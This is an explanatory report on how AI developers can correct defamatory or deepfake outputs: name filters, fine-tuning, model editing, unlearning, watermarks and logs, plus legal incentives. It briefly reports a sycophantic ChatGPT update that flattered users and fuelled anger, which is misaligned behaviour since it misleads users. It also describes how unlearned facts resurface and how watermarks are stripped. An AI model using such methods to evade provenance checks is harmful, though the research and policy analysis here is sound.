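The first months of enforcement provide little evidence on how often abuse happens. Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 major companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, to remind them of their duties. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC also advised platforms to give each request a number so that victims can track it. In Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Meta said it had already been complying for several months, although Instagram's link to the detailed form was a small note at the bottom of the screen.

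As of early December 2026, the FTC was not known to have sued any platform under the Act. Techdirt has asked platforms to publish how many takedown requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse. The Act does not require platforms to publish these figures, and none were known to be public.

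## What a developer can change after a harmful output

The Take It Down Act can force a website to delete a picture, but deleting it doesn't change the image generator that made it. China's duty to retrain, the GDPR's right to rectification and German orders against repetition can all require a change in what the system produces. Whether a company can comply depends on the technical fixes available to its engineers.

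In March 2023, ChatGPT was generating the false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct, as eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) recounts. The claim is short and plainly false, so it is a convenient test for each repair. ChatGPT might stop producing the exact sentence "Brian Hood was jailed for bribery" but still produce the accusation in other words or another language. Companies that use the model through an API might still receive it, and so might anyone running a downloaded copy, if the developer had released one. A repair can also suppress correct answers about other people named Brian Hood.

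### Filters, sources and instructions

Brian Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and this may be when it first blocked a name completely. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it reached Hood's name or a handful of others, including the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. 404 Media found that typing either professor's name anywhere in a prompt, even halfway through a conversation, also caused the error. According to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a fixed rule outside the model stopped the text before it reached the user.

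An engineer can add a name to a list of blocked names in minutes. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. The block stops the exact sentence and any rewording that contains the name. It would probably miss Brian Hood's name in Chinese characters, or an answer about "the mayor in the bribery case". It also blocks answers that name any other Brian Hood, and Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* points out that this can disrupt ordinary work, such as a teacher's. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the block affected only the consumer apps, so OpenAI's API customers could still receive the name and whatever the model said about the person.

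According to the complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), Meta removed Robby Starbuck's name from its chatbot's written answers after months of false claims about him, but its training data still contained the original falsehoods. Fortune reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and conceded that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

A more precise filter could use a second model to judge whether an answer accuses this Hood of a crime. It should catch most rewordings and translations, and allow most answers about other people with the same name. But it adds computation to every answer it checks, makes mistakes, and protects API customers only if the developer applies it to the API.

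If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the developer can also correct what the search returns. It can drop a page that wrongly says Hood went to prison, or rank a reliable account above it. This requires little work and takes effect once the search index updates. It doesn't help an API customer who uses the model without search. It also fails when the source is accurate but describes someone else with the same name, as with the lawyer Li Xiaoliang.

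The old claim can remain elsewhere in the system. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists search indexes, caches and an AI agent's long-term memory among the places where removed information can persist and return. Even when the search results include a correct page, the model may rely on a wrong one. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026), a small model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one with each question, and answered 59% of the questions correctly. The test was meant to be hard, and the largest current models would probably do better.

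The developer can instead put the correction into the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, for example "Brian Hood reported the bribery and did not go to prison for it." This also takes minutes, and it should work in most languages and for most rewordings of a question. A few such lines add little delay, but thousands would slow every answer, so the developer would need software that adds a correction only when its subject comes up.

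A model abandons what it is told in instructions more easily than what it learns in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince a large open-weight model of false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, using the most effective of 20 persuasive instructions they wrote for each claim. The model used the claims in its work but often dropped them when told to answer from its real beliefs or when a second model argued against them. The correction about Hood should hold better because it is true and the model has less evidence against it. Still, a user who insists on having read about Hood's sentence might lead the model to repeat the accusation.

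Training can make instructions more effective. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes training a small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its instructions as its own knowledge. On new statements, the share of answers that relied on the statement without mentioning the instructions rose from 9% to 86%. The method was for safety tests, but it could let a developer add corrections without retraining the model each time. Those corrections would not reach API customers who write their own instructions, or anyone with a downloaded copy.

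### Fine-tuning and direct editing

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. To correct the claim about Hood, the developer could generate thousands of varied texts, such as news reports, interviews and encyclopedia entries, that all give the true account, and train the model on them. Slocum and colleagues used this method with 40,000 generated documents for each claim. The trained models usually kept to the new claims under the challenges that had made instructions fail, except where the claims contradicted basic knowledge about the world. This method has some of the best evidence of any way to change what a model says about one subject. The correction also reaches API customers if they switch to the new version.

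Fine-tuning a model to correct an error can have side effects. Slocum and colleagues had to mix an equal number of ordinary web pages into the training data because otherwise the model kept mentioning the new claim in unrelated answers. A chatbot with this fault might bring up bribery when someone asks about Hood's road repairs. Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning a model on a single false fact made it worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. A repair meant to stop a model from making things up could therefore make that problem worse, although training on a true correction might do less damage.

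The developer has to retest the whole model after each round of training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Direct editing avoids the thousands of documents. It treats certain layers of the model as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads "Brian Hood", the layer receives a list of numbers *k*, multiplies it by a grid of weights *W*, and produces another list that makes some continuations more likely than others. The editor first finds an output *v* that leads to "a whistleblower" instead of "a convicted criminal". It then calculates the change Δ to the weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

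‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *v*‖² + λ · Σ ‖Δ*k*ᵢ‖²

The first part is small when Hood's name leads to the new output. The second part adds up how much the output changes for other subjects *k*ᵢ, and λ sets how strongly the method protects them. MEMIT, a widely used editor, applies this idea to several layers and many facts at once. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that should keep the output for protected subjects the same.

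Researchers usually check whether an edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is paraphrased, and keeps its unrelated answers the same. An edit can pass these checks and still be shallow. Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim without making the model's answers consistent. For example, an edited model might call Hood a whistleblower and then include him in a list of mayors with criminal records.

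Some edits are unsuitable for correcting defamation even when they work. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a method that redirects one concept to another in seconds. In the paper's example, the model answers questions about Stephen King with what it has learned about Donald Trump. Using this method on Hood would replace one false statement about him with many others.

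The damage can also add up over many edits. Anand made 1,000 edits to a small model and tested it on 174 unedited facts. With one gentle form of fine-tuning, the model's score on a general knowledge exam did not change, but its accuracy in the test with three competing documents fell from 59% to 47%. With MEMIT, it fell to 45%. A developer that edits its model after every complaint could thus make the cheaper repair of giving the model better sources less effective. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried dropped to the level of guessing on the exam, though every edit still counted as a success by the usual measures.

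Other experiments are more encouraging. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protected the parts of the weights most closely tied to general ability and largely preserved that ability through up to 20,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts through stories and found no loss on the same kind of exam. But exam scores would not have revealed the problem Anand found. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical edits, AlphaEdit was the most stable method over 100 edits, yet it was among the combinations that collapsed in Anand's test of 1,000. One edit for Hood is probably low-risk, but the effects of many edits over time are much harder to predict.

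### How machine unlearning works

Editing replaces one association with another, whereas machine unlearning tries to remove it. The developer assembles a "forget set", here passages saying that Hood went to prison, and a "retain set" of things the model should still get right, including the true story of the bribery case. Xu and colleagues give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to minimise

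*J* = *a* · *F* + *b* · *K* + *c* · *D*

*F* falls as the model becomes less likely to reproduce the forget set. *K* measures its errors on the retain set, and *D* measures how far its weights have moved from their original values. The developer chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to balance forgetting against damage.

Methods differ mainly in how they define *F*. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the forget set, but its *F* has no built-in limit, so it can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has such a limit and is usually more stable. Other methods train the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer. This approach suits Hood's case best if ChatGPT invented the accusation, since there may be no passage in the training data to forget. The developer would first have to find out what else the model associates with him. *What Should LLMs Forget?*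 (2025) proposes a systematic way to measure such associations for people who request erasure.

Collateral damage is hard to avoid when true and false statements involve the same people and events. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia that differed in how separately they stored biology and other subjects. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two of three methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. Removing the false claim about Hood cleanly could be harder, because it differs from the truth in a single detail, while biology is a large and fairly distinct subject.

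To measure success, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, compare three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a reference model that never saw the forget set. If *p* is the probability a model gives to the forgotten answer, then

remaining access = (*p*(unlearned) − *p*(reference)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(reference))

A result of 0 means the unlearned model matches the reference, and 1 means it has forgotten nothing. Researchers can calculate this because they teach the original model made-up facts and train the reference model without them. OpenAI would have no such reference model for Hood.

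### How removed knowledge comes back

Unlearning often fails when the question changes form. Ye and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of 200 famous people by training it to refuse questions about them. The probability of the correct answer fell by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences, and only 5% for multiple-choice questions.

A model can still reveal facts in one language after a developer has removed them in another. Skow and colleagues used unlearning to remove about 95% of a model's access to certain facts in one language, then tested the models across 174 combinations of language and script. With the weakest of three methods, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and the worst kept 75% of the original access. The strongest method reached 90% removal in 71% of languages but left 26% of the access in the worst one. In one example,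 unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters cut the probability of the right answer from 0.54 to below 0.001, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Hindi script. Unlearning in every language would help, but in their experiments it also did more damage to other knowledge.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko et al., 2026) found a similar pattern. A model that had learned facts in Turkish lost 95 of its 99 points on Turkish questions when it unlearned them in Turkish, but only 17 when it unlearned them in Chinese. If OpenAI applied unlearning only in English, its model might still tell a Turkish user that Hood went to prison.

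*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can connect two facts about a real person whom the question does not name. After unlearning, models failed direct questions about popular figures, but when they reasoned step by step, they wrote out the supposedly forgotten name in more than 74% of cases. For less famous people, they did not produce the name but still chose the right fact 60% to 90% of the time.

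Forgotten material can also return during normal use. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, could often recover it over several turns of conversation, for example by asking the model to correct itself. Later training can bring it back too. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of 10 fictitious authors, then trained it on similarly worded questions about other authors, and the forgotten names returned. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning largely prevented this. A developer that had removed the claim about Hood would still need to test for it after every update.

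Some of these tests may overstate the failure. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that recover knowledge by adding an optimised string of text to each question. They calculated that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers it seemed to recover. They also found that fine-tuning a model on information about some fictitious authors improved its multiple-choice answers about others it had never encountered.

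These objections apply mainly to tests that give the model new information. Asking the same question in Hindi script does not give it the answer, and a model could hardly guess an invented author's full name from questions about other authors. So there is still strong evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, although most of it comes from models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

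### Retraining and withdrawal

The most thorough way to remove data is to train a new model without it. The energy alone can cost several million dollars, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), and training a large model can take months. No company will do this for one false sentence. A developer can instead exclude the offending pages when it trains its next planned model, which adds little cost, but the victim has to wait for that model.

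A developer that retrained its model to remove a claim would still have to find every page, translation and copy that made the claim. If the model invented the claim, as in Holmen's case, retraining would not be certain to remove it.

Withdrawing the model stops it from repeating the falsehood in any wording or language, but also removes everything useful it does. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had falsely connected her to a rape accusation and made up links to news articles about it. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported on November 3 that Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and had said that Gemma wasn't meant for consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use it through an API.

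Google's removal closed one route to Gemma but did not change the model. According to *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by Senator Blackburn's office, Google considered this enough and described such errors as unavoidable in language models. Blackburn rejected both points. Google's reason for the removal has some merit, since developers have less need than the general public for a model that is reliable about senators. But a developer could build a public chatbot on Gemma, and its users could read the same accusation.

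### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Gemma is an open-weight model, and Blackburn's office said that more than 200 million people had downloaded it. The number of people is probably much smaller, because download counts usually include repeated and automated downloads. A downloaded model is an ordinary file that runs without contacting its developer, so Google can't switch it off, add a filter to it or send it an update. Users can also compress it, fine-tune it and publish the result under another name.

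Google could release a corrected version, ask download sites to remove the old one, and change the licence for future users. None of this would alter copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who installed the corrected version could also remove an external filter, which is why Skow and colleagues consider such safeguards weak once users have the weights.

A repair inside the model may not last either. Xiang and colleagues recovered 90% of the unlearned knowledge from an earlier version of Gemma and 50% from another open-weight model by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal calculations. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot make this adjustment. A company that runs its own copy of Gemma can at least filter that copy's answers, so correction is still possible, but each operator has to do it separately.

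### Which legal commands a developer can meet

Laws and courts ask for quite different things when they order a correction. The table applies their demands to the statement about Hood.

| Legal command | Can the developer do it? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop naming Hood in a chatbot | Yes, within days, but his namesakes disappear too | Yes, by asking about him |
| Stop accusing Hood in any wording or language | Mostly, by combining filters, better sources and fine-tuning | Only in part: one repetition proves failure, but no number of tests proves success |
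| Train the model further | Yes | Records can show that training took place, but only tests can show whether it helped |
| Remove the claim from the model | Perhaps, but the developer cannot prove it | No, without a reference model |
| Withdraw a hosted model | Yes, within days | Yes |
| Recall an open-weight model | No | No; nobody knows where all the copies are |

The Munich order against Google falls in the second row, and Article 14 of China's Interim Measures in the third. A request under the GDPR falls in the second row if correcting the output is enough, as the Hamburg authority's view implies. It falls in the fourth if the person also has a right to have their data erased from the model itself.

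Testing can still put an upper limit on how often the falsehood is likely to appear. If an examiner asks 1,000 varied questions about Hood and never sees the accusation, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This holds only if the test questions resemble those that users ask, in all their languages. A rate that low would almost completely fix the problem for a private person whom users ask about ten times a year, but a politician who comes up in a million conversations could still be falsely accused as many as 3,000 times.

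## Reaching copies that have left the service

Fixing a model changes only its later outputs. Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to make a fake clip of an official taking cash from a city safe, downloads it and posts it on several social networks. The developer cannot delete those posts, because they are on other companies' servers. It can help people find the clip and recognise it as AI-generated, but how much it can help depends mostly on what it did when its system made the clip.

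### Signed metadata

The simplest preparation is to write a record into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the picture or sound. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, the record can include which system made the file and when, and a digital signature reveals any later tampering. If the record also has a content number that matches an entry in the provider's logs, the official can send in an intact copy and the provider can trace it. He would not need to know the prompt, as the James Madison Institute's proposal would have required.

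The signature does not stop anyone from removing the record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some platforms delete metadata during upload, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out. In a test by The Washington Post, reposted by the AI Incident Database, all eight platforms tested stripped the marker from an AI-generated video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

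A platform can also read the record before deleting it and show its own label. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). In its second, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Labelling also varied with the generator used. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta AI that Instagram recognised.

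Even a correct label helps only viewers on the platform that shows it. If the platform has deleted the record from the file, anyone who downloads the clip there and reposts it elsewhere is posting an unmarked copy.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata disappears. An image generator adds one by making tiny changes to the pixels, or to the random noise from which it builds the picture. A detector looks for the resulting pattern. The watermark can also carry a pointer to the full signed record, so a provider that kept the record could use a screenshot to look it up.

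*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration. Many recent watermarks survived moderate JPEG compression, blur and small crops. Rotating the image by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise strong ones. The most damaging attacks used another AI model to redraw the picture, which replaced most of the watermark signal. Watermarks that a generator builds in from the start withstood redrawing much better than those added to a finished image, but none survived every alteration.

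Tests of single methods show a similar pattern. The method in *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) detected more than 90% of marked images after they lost up to 30% of their area, and 76% to 91% after they lost half. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports a score of 0.998 out of 1 after cropping but only 0.687 after rotation. In *Pixel Seal* (2025), compression in the common video formats H.264 and HEVC made every watermark harder to read than JPEG compression did, especially in combination with cropping. Social networks routinely compress uploaded videos, so a watermark in the clip of the official would have to survive compression on every platform.

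False alarms also matter on large platforms. Abud and colleagues allowed each detector to flag one unmarked image in 10,000. At that rate, a platform that received 10 million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

Text is the hardest to mark. One well-known method secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and makes the model slightly favour the green ones. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a marked text of 200 words contains 130 green words. An unmarked text of that length would contain about 100, and fewer than one in 10,000 would reach 130. The mark is harder to detect in a short text. In a 20-word post, the same share is 13 green words, which about 13% of unmarked posts would reach. Paraphrasing also makes the mark harder to detect. If someone rewords 60% of the 200-word text, the count falls to about 112, which about 5% of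 unmarked texts would reach.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) accordingly rates this method as fragile to paraphrase, and the text version of SynthID, Google's watermark, as moderately robust if the text is long. A one-sentence accusation against the official is too short for any of these methods to mark reliably.

Watermarks also need the provider's cooperation, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) note in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out.

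### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a picture, sound or video so that slightly altered copies get similar codes. It adds nothing to the file, so nobody can remove it. The provider computes the fingerprint at generation and stores it in a database, then compares it with the fingerprints of suspect copies. Exact matching is enough to find the identical copies covered by America's 48-hour rule, but finding a cropped clip requires looser matching, which produces more false matches.

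A platform can compute a fingerprint from any copy the official sends and use it to look for other copies without the developer's help. The developer needs its own stored fingerprint to confirm that its system made the clip.

Logs record what a system produced, when, and for which account. They are particularly useful for text, which loses any metadata when someone copies and pastes it. A provider can search its logs for a sentence from a post and find the user who requested it, if the user did not reword it much. The provider can then warn or suspend that user.

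### Marking rules in China and the EU

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have applied since September 1, 2025. Providers must write their name or code and a content number into the metadata, and in many cases add a visible label. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user can ask for a file without a visible label, but the provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

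Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers that an item is AI-generated if the metadata shows that it is. If only the uploader declares it, the platform must say that the item might be AI-generated. If the platform finds other traces of AI generation, it must say that the item is suspected to be AI-generated.

Yu Yonghe, a senior official at China's internet regulator, explained these choices in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu said watermarks would have been too demanding for many small platforms. To save costs, platforms do not have to run AI detection, and the metadata keeps only the latest platform that carried the file. A clip that has passed through five platforms therefore has no record of the first four. Yu reported that in the first four months, major AI services labelled more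 than 150 billion items and major platforms added notices to more than 220 million. These numbers do not give a labelling rate, because people never post most of what chatbots write.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, with a transitional period until December 2 for systems already on the market by then, according to the law firm Cobalt. Content in circulation before August does not need a mark. The maximum fine is the same as for refusing a Commission request under Article 93, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

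The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to comply. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, sound and video. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Fingerprints and logs are optional.

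The EU code requires stronger marks than the Chinese Measures, but it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A signed and watermarked clip could therefore appear on a European social network without notice to viewers, even if the provider had met all the code's requirements.

Signatories must also offer a free detector. The official could upload the clip and download a signed result to attach to his complaint. But when Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies in August 2026, seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one detector recognised all the images its own company's tool had made. Fact-checkers also have to try each company's detector in turn (IPTC, 2026). Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) says Google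 has been working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others. If they all used one watermark, a single detector could check for it.

### Why a mark does not prove falsity

A mark shows where content came from, but not whether it is false or unlawful. An AI-written article can be accurate, and an AI-made satire of the official can be lawful. A mark comes closest to proving falsity on a realistic video, because no camera recorded a scene that was entirely generated. But a genuine recording can carry the same mark after someone uses AI to remove an object from the background. The EU code encourages but does not require providers to record what kind of edit their system made.

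A missing mark proves even less, since the person who made the clip may have removed the mark or staged the scene with actors. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of unmarked content as unresolved. People can also forge marks. A corrupt official could add an AI watermark to a real recording of himself and dismiss it as fake. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA was never designed to determine authenticity, though its advocates have sometimes overstated what it can do.

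For these reasons, Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content circulates than for judging single items, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. A regulator could use such measurements to learn that large amounts of one generator's output were appearing on a platform, but they would do little to help the official who needs to deal with one clip.

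### One fake video on five platforms

The developer has signed and watermarked the clip, stored its fingerprint and logged the account that requested it. Suppose the user then posts the clip on five platforms. Two keep its metadata, a third matches fingerprints, and the other two do neither.

When the official sends a copy, the developer can confirm that its system made the clip, suspend the account, delete any saved version and try to block similar requests. Its options elsewhere depend on the platform.

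| Where the clip is | What the developer can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The two platforms that keep metadata | Send them the content number to search for | Find copies that someone screen-recorded before uploading, or make the platforms search |
| The platform that matches fingerprints | Send the fingerprint, which can find existing copies and catch new uploads | Tell from a match whether a post presents the clip as real or exposes it as fake |
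| The two platforms that do neither | Report posts if someone supplies their web addresses | Search for other copies, even though the watermark may still be in them |
| Private messages and downloaded files | Confirm the origin of a copy that someone sends in | Find or delete any of them |

Each of the five platforms decides whether to remove the clip from its own service, but a network would find it harder to ignore the official's denial if the developer confirmed that its system had generated the entire scene. The developer would have to check its logs first, because the watermark alone would not rule out an edited recording.

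Fingerprint matching is the most powerful of these tools and the easiest to misuse. If the third platform deletes every match automatically, it will also delete news reports that show the clip to debunk it. An employee should look at the matches before they are deleted, at least when the clip concerns a public official.

### Notifying people who received a falsehood

A provider knows which account requested an output and who its own API customers are, though usually not who those customers' users are. It does not know who saw the output on a social network.

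Notifying the person who ordered the fake clip would achieve nothing, since he knows it is fake. A duty to notify known recipients makes more sense for falsehoods the model itself invented, such as ChatGPT's story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons. The provider could show a correction the next time a user opened the conversation, which would cost very little per user.

A fingerprint can find many copies of one video, but finding the right conversations is harder because a chatbot words each answer differently. The provider would have to search its stored conversations for Holmen's name and then judge, probably with another model, whether each answer accused him of a crime. Searching a few months of conversations for one unusual name would hardly count as disproportionate effort under Article 19 of the GDPR, but searching for every accusation against someone with a common name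 might.

For each image or video, the provider would need to store a fingerprint, an account number and a date. At roughly 100 bytes per item, records for all 150 billion items that Chinese services labelled in four months would take up about 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Text takes more space because the provider has to keep the whole answer to search it by meaning. Even so, the main drawback would be reduced privacy for users.

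The EU code lets providers choose to keep fingerprints or logs, but they may record only outputs. They must also give users control over what is logged and for how long, and delete the data once it has served its purpose. Someone planning a fake video could presumably switch the logging off. A duty to notify could still fit these limits if it covered only conversations the provider already stored for other reasons. It would miss people who had deleted their chats, and would help victims less if they complained late.

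If a developer sent a notice based on a false denial, it would be telling readers that a true report was false. Requiring notices only after a court ruling, or after the victim supplied strong evidence, would reduce that risk, but more of the relevant conversations might be gone by then.

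## What correction duties reward in training and monitoring

Filters, logs and further training all cost money, and a company will tend to choose the cheapest combination that satisfies the law. Two laws that both require correction can therefore lead to very different engineering. A simple model of one company shows how, using illustrative numbers because most of the real ones are unknown for any actual service.

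### What a company would pay for

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 defamatory statements a year and each does $5,000 of harm, for a total of $5 million. Better training would cost $2 million a year and halve the number of statements. It would prevent $2.5 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs.

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so it owes $5 million in damages without the training. Spending $2 million on the training cuts the damages to $2.5 million and the company's total to $4.5 million, so it buys the training.

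Under notice and takedown, the company must act only on reported statements. Most victims never see what a chatbot tells other people, so few complain. Suppose 50 do, and each complaint costs $2,000 to check and fix, usually by adding a rule to an output filter, for a total of $100,000. If better training would halve the complaints but cost more than the $50,000 it saves, the company keeps its old model and goes on filtering.

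The company would make the same choice even if every victim complained. The training would then prevent 500 complaints and save the company $1 million, but that is only half of what the training costs. The company pays for the repair, which costs less than the harm.

Fines for repetition raise the company's costs considerably without making the training worthwhile. Suppose the company owes $250,000, close to the maximum fine behind the Munich order against Google, each time a reported statement reappears. If 20% of reported statements get past its filter once, fifty complaints a year lead to 10 repetitions and $2.5 million in fines. A better filter would cost $500,000 and let through 2%, or one repetition a year.

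| What the company buys | Cost of the measure | Handling complaints | Fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Better training | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,250,000 | $3,300,000 |
| A better filter | $500,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $850,000 |
| Both | $2,500,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $2,675,000 |

The company buys the filter. Adding the training would save it only another $175,000, and the 950 unreported statements continue to do harm. A 2% leak rate is probably optimistic for a filter that has to catch every rewording.

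The table leaves out the lawful answers that the filter blocks, because they cost the company so little. If each one costs ten cents in goodwill, the company could block more than two million of them to avoid a single fine and still save money.

Strict liability gives the best result in this model, but only because every victim in it collects damages. The training pays for itself only if victims recover at least 80% of the harm. If just 50 of them sue and win, the company owes $250,000 and the training saves it only $125,000. Victims who never learn of an accusation can't complain or sue over it. Courts could multiply damages to make up for the missing cases, but they would have to guess how many there were.

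Fault-based liability can work better than this, at least in theory. If courts consider a company careless for not buying training that costs $2 million and prevents $2.5 million of harm, buying the training frees the company from all liability. The purchase is worthwhile if victims would otherwise recover at least 40% of the total harm. But a judge would need to know what the training costs and how well it works. The industry standard that the Hangzhou court applied would not require the training if competitors skip it too.

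The model leaves out developers' commercial reasons to improve training. Training that makes a chatbot invent less improves its answers on every subject, and customers will pay for that. ChatGPT stopped calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer after OpenAI added web search, which OpenAI would probably have done without any complaint. The model predicts only how much extra effort a legal duty will produce, and under a notice rule it predicts very little extra effort on training.

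### Why looking for errors can be a loss

Suppose the same company, under notice and takedown, could pay $100,000 for an audit that has the chatbot answer questions about thousands of people and checks the answers against reliable sources. The audit finds 300 of the 1,000 errors. Because the company now knows about them, it has to fix them, which costs $2,000 each, or $600,000 in total. Only one error in 20 leads to a complaint, so fixing the 300 avoids 15 complaints, which would have cost the company $30,000. The audit therefore leaves the company $670,000 worse off.

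If the audit finds the errors early enough to prevent the harm, the victims are $1.5 million better off. Under strict liability, the company would want the audit because it would spend $700,000 to avoid $1.5 million in damages. The loss arises only when the duty depends on what the company knows.

It grows if the law also fines the company for repeating any error it knows about, however it found out. Even with the better filter, 300 known errors would lead to six repetitions and another $1.5 million in fines.

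Wilful ignorance means deliberately avoiding knowledge that would create a duty. It doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A manager can avoid learning about misuse by cutting the testing budget, sending complaints to a department with no engineers, or deleting logs after a few days. Deleting logs also protects users' privacy, so an outsider often can't tell whether the main reason was privacy or avoiding knowledge of misuse.

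American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only in narrow circumstances. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that knows its chatbot defames some people does not necessarily believe that it has defamed a particular mayor. Skipping an audit is hardly a deliberate step to avoid learning that it defamed him, but throwing away a complaint from him unread would be.

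Lawmakers have three main remedies. The mildest is to protect companies that search in good faith, as Article 7 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) does for hosts. In the model, a strong version of this protection would remove the $1.5 million in fines, but searching would still cost the company $670,000, so it would have no financial reason to search.

A law can also require audits. The DSA makes very large services pay for an independent audit every year, and Chinese providers have to review their inputs and outputs. The company will then prefer an audit that finds few errors. An audit that costs the same $100,000 but finds only 30 errors leaves the company $157,000 worse off instead of $670,000. It therefore matters a lot who writes the test questions. China's national standard sets a minimum number of questions, but providers update the question banks themselves.

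The strongest remedy is liability for what the company should have known, which already exists in China's Civil Code. If courts would hold the company liable for the 300 errors that an ordinary audit would have found, the audit pays for itself once victims would otherwise recover about 45% of the harm. However, hindsight makes an error look easy to find when a judge decides whether an ordinary audit would have found it. A company that can't predict the standard may block whole subjects to be safe. Protecting companies that ran a competent audit from liability for errors the audit missed would reduce that uncertainty. In the United States, public figures can't rely on what the company should have known, because they have to prove actual malice.

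### Evidence of over-removal

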